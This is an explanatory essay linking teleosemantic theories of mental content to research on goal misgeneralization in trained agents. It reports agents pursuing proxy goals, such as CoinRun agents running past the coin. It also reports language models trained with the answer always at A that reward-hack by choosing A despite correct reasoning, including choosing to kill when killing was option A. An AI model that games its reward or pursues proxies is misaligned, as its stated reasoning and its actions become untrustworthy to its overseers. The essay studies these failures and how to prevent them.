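# Does training history predict the goals a neural network pursues in new situations?

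## What would it mean for training history to fix what a network wants?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well on the tasks its developers have set. Some networks act, for example by playing games, steering robots or carrying out jobs on a computer, and developers call these networks agents and speak of their goals. Training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet, so developers who have rewarded it for one thing need to know what it will pursue in the others.

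In the 1980s, the philosophers Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske each proposed that what a mental state is about depends on the history of selection or learning that produced it. The theories that grew from their work are called teleosemantics. On one version, a desire is for whatever effect explains why the desire exists. If this applies to trained networks, a network wants the effects for which training reinforced its inner states.

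### Content and function

Philosophers call what a mental state is about its content. The content of a belief that spring is coming is spring's arrival, and the content of a desire for chocolate is chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that content sets the standard by which a belief is true or false and a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. A desire's content is its satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would satisfy it. Someone who wants chocolate and gets carob still has an unsatisfied desire, even if the carob tastes good enough that they never notice.

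A theory of content has to explain why the condition is chocolate rather than carob or sweetness, and it has to allow for mistakes. The simplest proposal, that a state is about whatever causes it, doesn't allow for them. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If the inner state that normally goes with cats is about whatever causes it, then it is about paper too, and you have made no mistake.

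Teleosemanticists take their account of error from biology. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why a cardiologist can call it defective. But not everything a heart does is a function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a two-part test. The function of X is Z if (1) Z results from X's being there and (2) X is there because it does Z. Pumping blood and making a thumping noise both result from having a heart, so both pass the first part. Only pumping passes the second, since animals have hearts because ancestral hearts pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, makes the same distinction with the nose, which has the function of helping its owner breathe but not of holding up glasses.

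The first part of the test makes malfunction hard to understand, because pumping is not among the results of a heart that cannot pump. The second part counts too many things as functions. If a man grips a live pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, so letting the current through would count as its function. Wright later conceded the point. Most successors dropped the first part and tightened the second by requiring a process of selection. Under Karen Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. This causal requirement excludes thumping as a function of the heart. Evolution selected hearts that thump, but this was "selection for" pumping, because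 pumping made the causal difference and thumping merely came along with it.

### Desires as products of selection and learning

Papineau applied this idea to desires. In his 1993 formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a desire's satisfaction condition is "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". An effect is a desire's biological purpose if past selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form it, because the desire produced that effect. Beliefs get their content from the desires they help satisfy. If a desire for food and a belief together lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is that the fridge holds food, because only then would the trip satisfy the desire.

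Every effect has further effects, so we have to decide which one a desire is for. Drinking puts water in the body, which keeps the animal alive, which lets it breed. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) chooses an early effect, which he calls the component's specific function. This is the most immediate effect that the component has the job of producing. A desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if the stomach is failing and the water does no good, just as a heart has done its job once it has pumped, even if the lungs fail. The choice also matters for trained agents, because their rewards come at the end of a chain of effects too.

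Critics doubt that the rule gives people the desires they actually have. Someone may want sex but not babies, even though having babies is what increased fitness. Someone may also form a desire that nobody has had before, and which therefore has no history of selection, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree with carrots for horns. Papineau can answer that the concepts that make up the new desire got their content in older desires. He would then have to explain why some desires get their content as a whole and others get it from their component concepts.

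Dretske's account relies on history within a single lifetime. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, the pellets taste good, and a link forms between that visual state and pecking. Dretske requires that the inner state correlate with a feature of the environment, that the animal learn to produce the behaviour when in that state, and that it learn this partly because of the correlation. When these conditions hold, learning has recruited the state as an indicator of red pellets, and the state now represents them. Dretske was willing to call this state the bird's belief that red pellets are in front of it. He counted the pecking as an action because the state's connection with red pellets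 helps to explain why the state causes pecking. The good taste drives the recruitment, and reward plays the same role in a machine.

### From birds to networks

Reinforcement learning puts a network in something like the bird's position. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that maps observations to actions. Developers write the program that assigns reward, for instance one point whenever the agent reaches a certain object. They also decide the training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each kind. A situation is off-distribution if training included that kind of situation very rarely or never.

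A network learns through gradient updates. Each update computes a loss, a number that falls as the network's performance improves, then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. The formula is s → s − η∇L, where s is the full set of weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. Many different settings of the weights may fit the same training data equally well, and a learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one of them over the rest.

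Butlin argues that whether a network that learns in this way has goals depends on the kind of learning. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning. It assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories for each image, and the training procedure compared its answer with the correct label and corrected the weights. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. Some inner pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and training preserved the link from that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet pursues nothing, so Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet's answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so it never learns anything about consequences.

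DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, does. It estimates, for each situation s and action a, the total future reward Q(s, a) that it can expect. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If a move leads to a situation in which a large reward is close, the estimate for that move rises. On later attempts the estimate for the move before it rises too, and so on back along the chain. The agent can thus come to prefer a move that pays nothing now because of what the move makes possible. This sensitivity to what Butlin calls instrumental value is, on the 2022 account, what separates an agent from something that merely performs a function, such as a heart.

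In Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends entirely on its history. A second network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN move for move would behave identically but would not be an agent. DQN itself remains an agent even after its developers freeze its weights. Butlin accepts the implication that a chance replica of a living person, the "swampman" of a well-known thought experiment, would not immediately be an agent.

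The last part of Butlin's paper ties a system's goal to greater cumulative reward. A system has a goal when one can explain some of its outputs by their tendency to bring about more reward over a stretch of interaction. This is a thin notion of a goal, because two agents that had both learned from reward would be described in the same terms even though they might head for quite different objects in a new room. Butlin explicitly excludes having a goal in mind, and acting in a goal-directed way as opposed to from habit. To identify a goal out in the world, one would have to apply something like Papineau's rule to states inside the network and ask which nearby effect of each state led training to keep it.

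### Does gradient descent select anything?

That step assumes that training is a kind of selection, and there are reasons to doubt it. On Millikan's and Neander's versions of the theory, only things produced by copying have functions. A heart has one because it descends from earlier hearts through reproduction. Gradient descent alters a single network in place, without copying it or producing variants and discarding the less successful ones. Each gradient step also already points towards lower loss, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful.

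Garson's generalized theory removes the first obstacle because it does not require copying. An activity can be a trait's function because it led the trait to persist where alternatives did not. Synapses do not reproduce, for example, but the brain keeps some and loses others because of what they do. Similarly, an animal that tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and gets food only for the last, keeps pulling the lever. A standard counterexample, which Garson takes up in a later paper, is a beach where hard rocks outlast soft ones, though nobody thinks the function of their hardness is to resist erosion. To exclude such cases, Garson's theory requires that the competition take place within a population. This requirement raises the problem again for networks, because the weights before a gradient step never exist at the same time as the weights after it. Garson also intends the theory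 to cover organisms, not artifacts.

Others see no serious obstacle. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. They acknowledge that weights do not change at random but consider this difference irrelevant, because normal and abnormal performance have a clear meaning under both evolution and training. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in the random starting weights and describes training as highly directed selection that strengthens some of the patterns among them and weakens others.

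Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, does not require a population for adaptation. Arthur requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that the system change gradually enough to keep its gains. For example, someone who spun all 23 letter wheels of a combination lock once a second would wait about 10²⁵ years for a given phrase. Leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter cuts the wait to about ten minutes, with one lock and no offspring. Arthur argues that gradient descent also meets these conditions. Random draws of training data supply the variation, bad settings do not last because large losses produce large steps, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation, compares this with selective breeding, and offers the application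 to gradient descent mainly to stimulate ideas.

In reinforcement learning, the case for calling training a selection process is stronger when we look at behaviour rather than weights. An agent in training tries different actions, partly at random, and the actions that lead to reward become more frequent. This is trial-and-error learning, whatever arithmetic adjusts the weights, and Millikan, Papineau and Garson all accept trial-and-error learning as a source of functions. It seems fair to grant the historical theorist that this is selection, and to ask instead what it selects for.

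Philosophers who have applied such theories to networks disagree about that. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models have inner states that are about the world and not only about text, particularly models tuned with human feedback, whose histories connect them with the world in the right way. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2026) reaches a more modest conclusion about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to encode words. Mallory argues that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear, and classes them as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

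*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, rejects the appeal to training history outright. It proposes that a component's function comes from its contribution to whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. On this view, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next word. The builders need not understand how the parts work. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form fracture-resistant plates, and the abstract argues that forming plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans didn't know about it. The abstract favors looking at present use because researchers who study the insides of networks want to predict and fix failures, and a component's current role may differ from the one training gave it.

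### Two jobs for content, two kinds of history

Besides predicting failures, content might set a standard for which of an agent's performances count as successes and which as failures. Etiological theories, which derive content from history, are well suited to setting such a standard. As Garson explains, a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present dispositions, so a trait can have a function it is unable to perform. It can also have a function it rarely performs. Papineau points out that the function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, even though nearly all of them die without doing so. A historical theorist can therefore maintain that an agent wants one thing even if it pursues another every time, counting each episode as a failure, so nothing the agent does could refute the claim.

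A claim about what the bird wants has to meet a stricter standard if it is meant to predict behavior. Suppose that every red pellet the bird ever ate was also round, and that an experimenter now offers it red cubes and green balls. The claim that the bird is after red things is useful as a prediction only if the bird tends to choose the cubes. Historical theorists also have a reason to care about prediction. Dretske wanted content to explain why the bird pecks, and such an explanation should give some idea of what the bird will do next.

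How well training history can predict a network's goals also depends on how much of that history is counted. A network's reward history is the record of which behaviours and outcomes training rewarded or penalised. The full training history adds the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning algorithm. Anyone who had all of that could in principle repeat the training, get the same network, and run it in a new situation to see what it does. This would do little to support a theory of what networks want, because the prediction would come from rebuilding the network rather than from knowing its goals.

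Papineau's rule and Dretske's conditions draw on something much closer to the reward history, because they depend on which effect, or which correlation, led to a state being kept. Two training runs can share a reward program and a training distribution and differ only in their random seeds. Their reward histories will differ in detail, because the two agents encounter different things early in training, but the same features of the world will have accompanied reward in both. If the agents then behave differently off-distribution, a list of those features will not explain why.

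The objection to the historical theory begins with co-rewarded features, which were always or nearly always present together when the agent earned reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin and the far end of the level were such features. If two features always appeared together during rewarded training, the agent could have learned to pursue the first, the second or both, and its reward history cannot determine which it wants. This is a version of a complaint the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 1990. Trained agents pursue unintended goals when such features separate, and those are the situations for which developers need a prediction.

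## What do trained agents do when two rewarded features come apart?

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a string of moves. Over 200 million steps of training, the agents learned to get past whatever stood between them and the right-hand end.

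The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had required the same moves. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, but it had learned something closer to going right. Agents trained from several random seeds did the same.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill?

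Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for an agent that earns little reward off-distribution while still acting capably, as if in pursuit of a goal other than the one training rewarded. An agent that misses the coin because it falls into the first pit doesn't qualify, since that failure doesn't suggest it was pursuing something else. They say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. They argue that almost every real-world problem meets both conditions.

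To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One explanation is that it has some goal R and heads for it. The other is that it is a mere device, with a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Since nobody knows which goal or which rule, each explanation averages over the candidates. For goals this gives

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where η(R) is how likely goal R seemed beforehand. The formula for devices has the same form. An agent misgeneralizes if its reward is low and p_agent(τ) is, on average, higher than p_device(τ). The researchers tried the calculation on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When the paths led to the place where the goal used to be, the probability of a goal-directed agent came out at 0.9999. When they wandered at random until they struck a memorized route, it was 0.07.

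The researchers acknowledge that the calculations quickly become intractable for anything large and complex. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define how little reward counts as low. The definition also covers only behaviour. An agent can meet it without any inner state that represents the end of the level, so meeting it is not enough for a desire in Papineau's sense.

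Still, agents do seem to behave as if they had goals in situations unlike their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, or two such objects in successive stages. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs and running each pair 100 times. The agents had not been trained to choose between objects, and if they had chosen erratically, no ranking of the objects would have fitted their choices. But when Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents trained in two stages also kept favouring features of their first goal after the second stage had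 stopped rewarding those features.

### What was the CoinRun agent after?

The goal of "going right" is a guess based on the agent's behaviour, and other goals fit the same runs. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall that the coin had always been next to, or for the spot where the coin used to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result in the second way, saying that the agent ignored the coin and navigated to the coin's original location.

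Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for a particular place. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. An agent whose goal was the wall, or the coin's old place in front of it, should have stopped there or turned back. Because any agent will sometimes hit the coin by chance, the researchers also worked out how often one that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin did have a slight influence.

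The training method used two networks with a shared base. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

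The critic had also learned a proxy, but a different one from the actor's. In the runs with the permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor was pursuing "move right" while the critic valued being at the wall. They attribute the difference to the two networks' different inductive biases. An actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the coin.

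One training run, with one reward program and one set of levels, left two parts of the same agent tracking different features, neither of which was the feature the program rewarded. This makes it harder to infer a single goal from the reward history.

### Proxies that sometimes fail

The proxy never failed during training in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues also tested what happens when it does. They first trained agents to guide a mouse to cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. The agents still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and widened the region step by step from size 1 to size 16. With a wider region, going to the corner no longer guarantees the cheese, so looking for it starts to earn more reward. The agents improved as the region grew, but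 they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, where agents had to choose between matching an object's colour and matching its shape, they mostly followed colour.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with regions up to size 10 and tried a correction. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed the agent's runs to GPT-4, a language model, which identified in 80% of queries that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. GPT-4 then compared pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and its preferences were used to build a new reward function. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this reward function. For seven of the region sizes, it generalized better than an agent trained on the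 ordinary reward. There was no gain at size 1, because going to the corner always led to the cheese during training, so the new reward function never penalized corner-seeking.

A proxy can also be a step on the way to the reward. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues put twice as many chests as keys in the training mazes, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

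Papineau's rule might predict something like this, since it ties a desire to an early effect in the chain, and getting a key comes before opening a chest. Langosco and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. Keys turn up more often than rewards do, so agents may learn to pursue keys more easily.

### How rare can the telling cases be?

The obvious remedy is to separate the two features during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels. Randomizing the coin's position in a larger share of training levels helped further.

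Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a small share might not be enough. They call a level non-distinguishing if every perfect way of pursuing a proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if some perfect way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, C. If the cheese is elsewhere in the maze, an agent can go straight to the corner and stay there without ever reaching the cheese.

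Suppose that the score on each level runs from 0 to 1, and call the share of distinguishing levels in training α. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. On average, then, it falls short of the best possible score by at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so let ε be how far below the best average score it may stop. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy scores within ε of the best. Suppose α = 1% and ε = 0.02. The agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in training, well below ε. If it is then deployed where 90% of levels are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.5 on each by pursuing the proxy, its average score will be more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best.

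The original CoinRun experiment is the limiting case, with α = 0. An agent that ran right in every level could be exactly optimal, so more training on the same levels would not favor any other behavior.

The theorem proves only that misgeneralization is possible. A policy that goes for the cheese in every maze also falls within the tolerance, and it scores at least as well. Whether training finds this policy or the misgeneralizing one depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out of the theorem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of situation goal-environment ambiguity and gives another example. Even if every label in training is correct, a system might learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both are optimal until the system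 meets a case that would fool the engineer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how many distinguishing levels agents need in practice. They built small versions of the mazes and trained agents on levels drawn from a fixed mixture, which is the standard method. In the cheese maze and in Keys and Chests, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough. The result in the dish game also depended on how the maze was encoded in the agent's input. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, agents were fairly robust even with fewer distinguishing levels.

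Training in the cheese maze lasted 200 million steps, and no game lasted more than 128, so each agent played at least 1.5 million games. Agents trained in the standard way still misgeneralized when 1% of those games, more than 15,000, had the cheese away from the corner.

Longer training reduced misgeneralization a little. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem if more training means a smaller ε. With a lower share of distinguishing levels, extending training brought diminishing returns, even at 1.5 billion steps.

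### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the standard training objective, which maximizes the average score over a fixed mixture of levels, with minimax regret. An agent's regret on a level is the highest possible score minus the agent's score. In minimax regret training, an adversary, which is a program, searches for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary chooses more of those mazes until the mouse learns to go for the cheese.

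Their second theorem covers an ideal version of this. If a policy's worst case is within ε of the best possible worst case, its average score will be at most ε below the best on any mixture of levels the agent later meets. With ε = 0.02, the loss in the earlier example falls from more than 0.45 to at most 0.02. This assumes the agent can see the whole level, and the guarantee is weaker otherwise. The developers must also be able to train on distinguishing levels and give the right reward there.

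It matters that the adversary selects mazes for high regret rather than low scores. In the cheese maze, an adversary that selected for low scores filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every agent scores zero in those mazes, so there was nothing to learn from them. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not favor them.

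In practice the method was better than standard training, though not perfect. When 1% of levels in the cheese maze were distinguishing levels, standard training failed, but every version of the regret method prevented misgeneralization. The most advanced version altered existing levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

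However, calculating exact regret requires a program that can already solve each level. Without one, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has ever reached. In Keys and Chests, these estimates were unreliable because agents seldom reached a high score where chests were scarce, and the most advanced adversary did worse than standard training. Some trained mice also failed at a few of the 122 cheese positions tested in a single maze, though they succeeded at most of them.

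When the training mixture contained no levels that distinguished the two features, the method worked only if the adversary could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The method corrects the agent by adding the missing cases to its training history.

### Robots and language models

The agents described so far are small networks in simple games. In 2026 researchers found similar behaviour in much larger systems, including robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These systems learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so the definition of goal misgeneralization fits them only loosely, but their training leaves the same kind of ambiguity. If the butter is in the same place in every demonstration, the demonstrations fit both "reach for the butter" and "reach for that place".

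Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six such controllers by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the six closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now lay. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

In that test, either the familiar scene or the wording of the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place. To find out which, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three of the controllers still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The controllers had therefore made two different errors in the first test, some following the scene and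 others the wording of the instruction.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a controller called Being-H0.5 always succeeded when told to pick the top object, and succeeded 95% of the time when told to pick the red one and red was on top. It failed when told to pick the bottom or blue one, often grasping the upper object whatever the instruction.

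Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions in which option A was always the right answer. The reward was correct every time, and a model could earn it in full by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled, alongside models that had trained on shuffled answers from the start.

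Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, got 82% right after training on shuffled answers. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from about 67% to 26%, close to chance, and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models kept solving the problems with the same reward and questions, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model also shifted towards A. How far a model shifted also varied with the random seed.

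Some of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics, much as the CoinRun agent kept its skill. In one problem, juice box B costs $5 more than a $4 box, juice box C costs $7 more than the same $4 box, and the question is how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5-3B worked out the prices as $9 and $11 and found the difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. A second language model graded Qwen2.5-3B's work and found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66% of the test problems.

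Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They rewarded a model for answering questions with one label, and its accuracy on the same questions with a different label fell from 40% to zero.

The tendency to choose A also extended beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the version trained on shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues also asked the first model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when killing was option A, and never when killing was option B.

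The models then got 200 more steps of training with the answers shuffled. Some largely recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the biology and management questions. When killing was option A, the model still picked it 70% of the time.

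## Does a history in which two features always went together leave the content open?

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are usually flies that it can eat. A state of the frog's brain links the sight to the snap. Fodor used this state to argue that a history of selection cannot fix what a mental state is about. He had once devised a historical theory of content but quickly gave it up.

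The argument assumes, for simplicity, that in the frog's habitat every fly was a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing was a fly. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can set it out in four steps:

1. On a historical theory, the frog's state is about whatever its detector has the function of detecting.
2. The detector has its function because snapping at certain things was adaptive for the frog's ancestors.
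3. If two kinds of thing always coincide, snapping at one is exactly as adaptive as snapping at the other.
4. So we can equally well say that the detector's function is to detect flies or that it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

If the content of the frog's state depends on which description we choose, history has not fixed it. The choice matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a passing pellet has made a mistake if its state is about flies, but not if its state is about small, dark, moving things.

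Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, gives a mathematical version of the third step. He imagines a creature with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near, and makes the creature eat it. Most of these things are peaches. The mechanism's contribution to fitness, when we treat it as a detector of some feature F, is

P(F) × (average payoff when F is present) + P(not F) × (average payoff when F is absent).

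Suppose that in 100 encounters the creature meets nine peaches, worth 5 each, one orange fungus, worth −2, and 90 things worth nothing. If we treat the mechanism as a peach detector, its contribution is 0.09 × 5 + 0.91 × (−2/91) = 0.43. If we treat it as a detector of orange, round things, which have an average payoff of 4.3, its contribution is 0.10 × 4.3 = 0.43. The results must agree, even though one orange, round thing was not a peach, because both sums add up the same 100 encounters under different labels. Similarly, a CoinRun agent's total reward in training is the same whether we describe the agent as getting coins or as reaching the end of the level.

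### Selection for and selection of

The standard reply to Fodor is the causal requirement that rules out thumping as a function of the heart. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated it in 1984 with a child's toy. The toy is a cylinder containing two layers with holes, and the holes in the lower layer are smaller. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, then shakes the toy, and the small red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and of small balls, but selection for smallness only, because a large red ball would have stayed at the top and a small green one would have fallen through.

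So a function can be settled even when two features always went together. Redness and smallness went together perfectly in the toy, but only smallness got the balls to the bottom. Fodor later fell back on features that cannot occur separately, such as having three sides and having three angles. That version of the problem has little bearing on trained agents, because an agent that pursued one such feature would do the same things as an agent that pursued the other.

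Many philosophers have used Sober's distinction to argue that the frog's state is about flies. The detector would not have evolved if small, dark things had been pellets rather than flies, and frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. The connection with flies therefore seems more robust.

*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) traces how philosophers extended this argument. Some argued that the frog's state is about food, because frogs would have evolved to catch something else if flies had not been food. In 1995, Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths extended the reasoning further. If food had not increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did, so the state must be about fitness-enhancing things. The same would be true of every state that natural selection has produced in any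 animal, which is absurd. Applied to trained agents, the same reasoning implies that they all want reward, since training would not have reinforced coin-seeking if coins had earned nothing.

### Several causes in one chain

The frog differs from the toy because more than one of the candidate features helped cause the selection. Neander illustrated the problem with an antelope gene that changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake and so lets it move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. The antelope is then better fed, resists disease better and is more likely to survive and breed. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it. Both the look of the prey and its food value would have contributed to the detector's selection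 even if the two had not always gone together, for example if half of the small, dark things had been inedible.

Goode and Griffiths concluded that the candidates for what the frog's state is about do not compete. A polar bear's coat is warm and heavy, and we can ask which of these properties selection favoured it for. But they thought it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured the coat for being warm or for enhancing fitness, because the coat enhances fitness by being warm. Similarly, they thought the frog's state could be about dark dots for a neuroanatomist, flies for an ecologist and fitness-enhancing things for a population geneticist, and they considered this indeterminacy harmless.

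Artiga rejects both this view and the argument it was meant to replace. If what a frog's state is about depends on who is studying the frog, the theory no longer explains content in terms of natural facts. Goode and Griffiths are also wrong to treat being warm and enhancing fitness like being red and being coloured. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so it makes no sense to ask what would have happened to a red ball with no colour. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, as it would be in a hot climate, so we can ask what would have happened to a warm coat that did not enhance fitness.

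Artiga's own objection to the argument from robustness is that it changes Sober's test. Sober starts with an actual outcome, the small red balls at the bottom, and asks which of their properties produced it. Defenders of "fly" as the content imagine a world in which flies look different and frogs have evolved a different detector, so they change the outcome as well as the cause. They also make content depend on facts that seem irrelevant to what actual frogs detect. Suppose flies are good for frogs because they carry a certain protein. Whether frogs would have switched to other prey if flies had lacked it depends on whether other animals with the protein are poisonous or too fast to catch. Artiga concludes that Sober's distinction between causes and features that merely came along cannot be used to choose between features that were all causes.

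### The coin and the wall

In the CoinRun levels of Langosco and colleagues, the coin triggered the reward and the wall next to it did not. If the coin had been halfway along the level, the agent would still have earned the points for reaching it and nothing for reaching the wall. By Sober's test, training selected for getting the coin. Fodor's argument fails here because the causal history distinguishes the coin from the wall, even though the two were always together in training.

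This argument rests on facts about the actual training, even though no training level had the coin halfway along. The reward program ran during training and awarded points for the coin, and how it worked determines what it would have done with a coin elsewhere. Similarly, we know without trying it that a large red ball would stay at the top of Sober's toy, because the holes that did the sorting are too small for it.

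Including the program in the history also removes a more radical doubt, which Saul Kripke raised about the meaning of words. Any list of past cases fits many rules. The points awarded in CoinRun fit "reach the coin", but they also fit "reach the coin if it is next to a wall, and otherwise avoid it". A record of situations and points is not enough to exclude the second rule, but we can exclude it by looking at the program, which contained no such condition. It therefore seems reasonable to count the program as part of the history, if history includes what produced the rewards as well as when they came.

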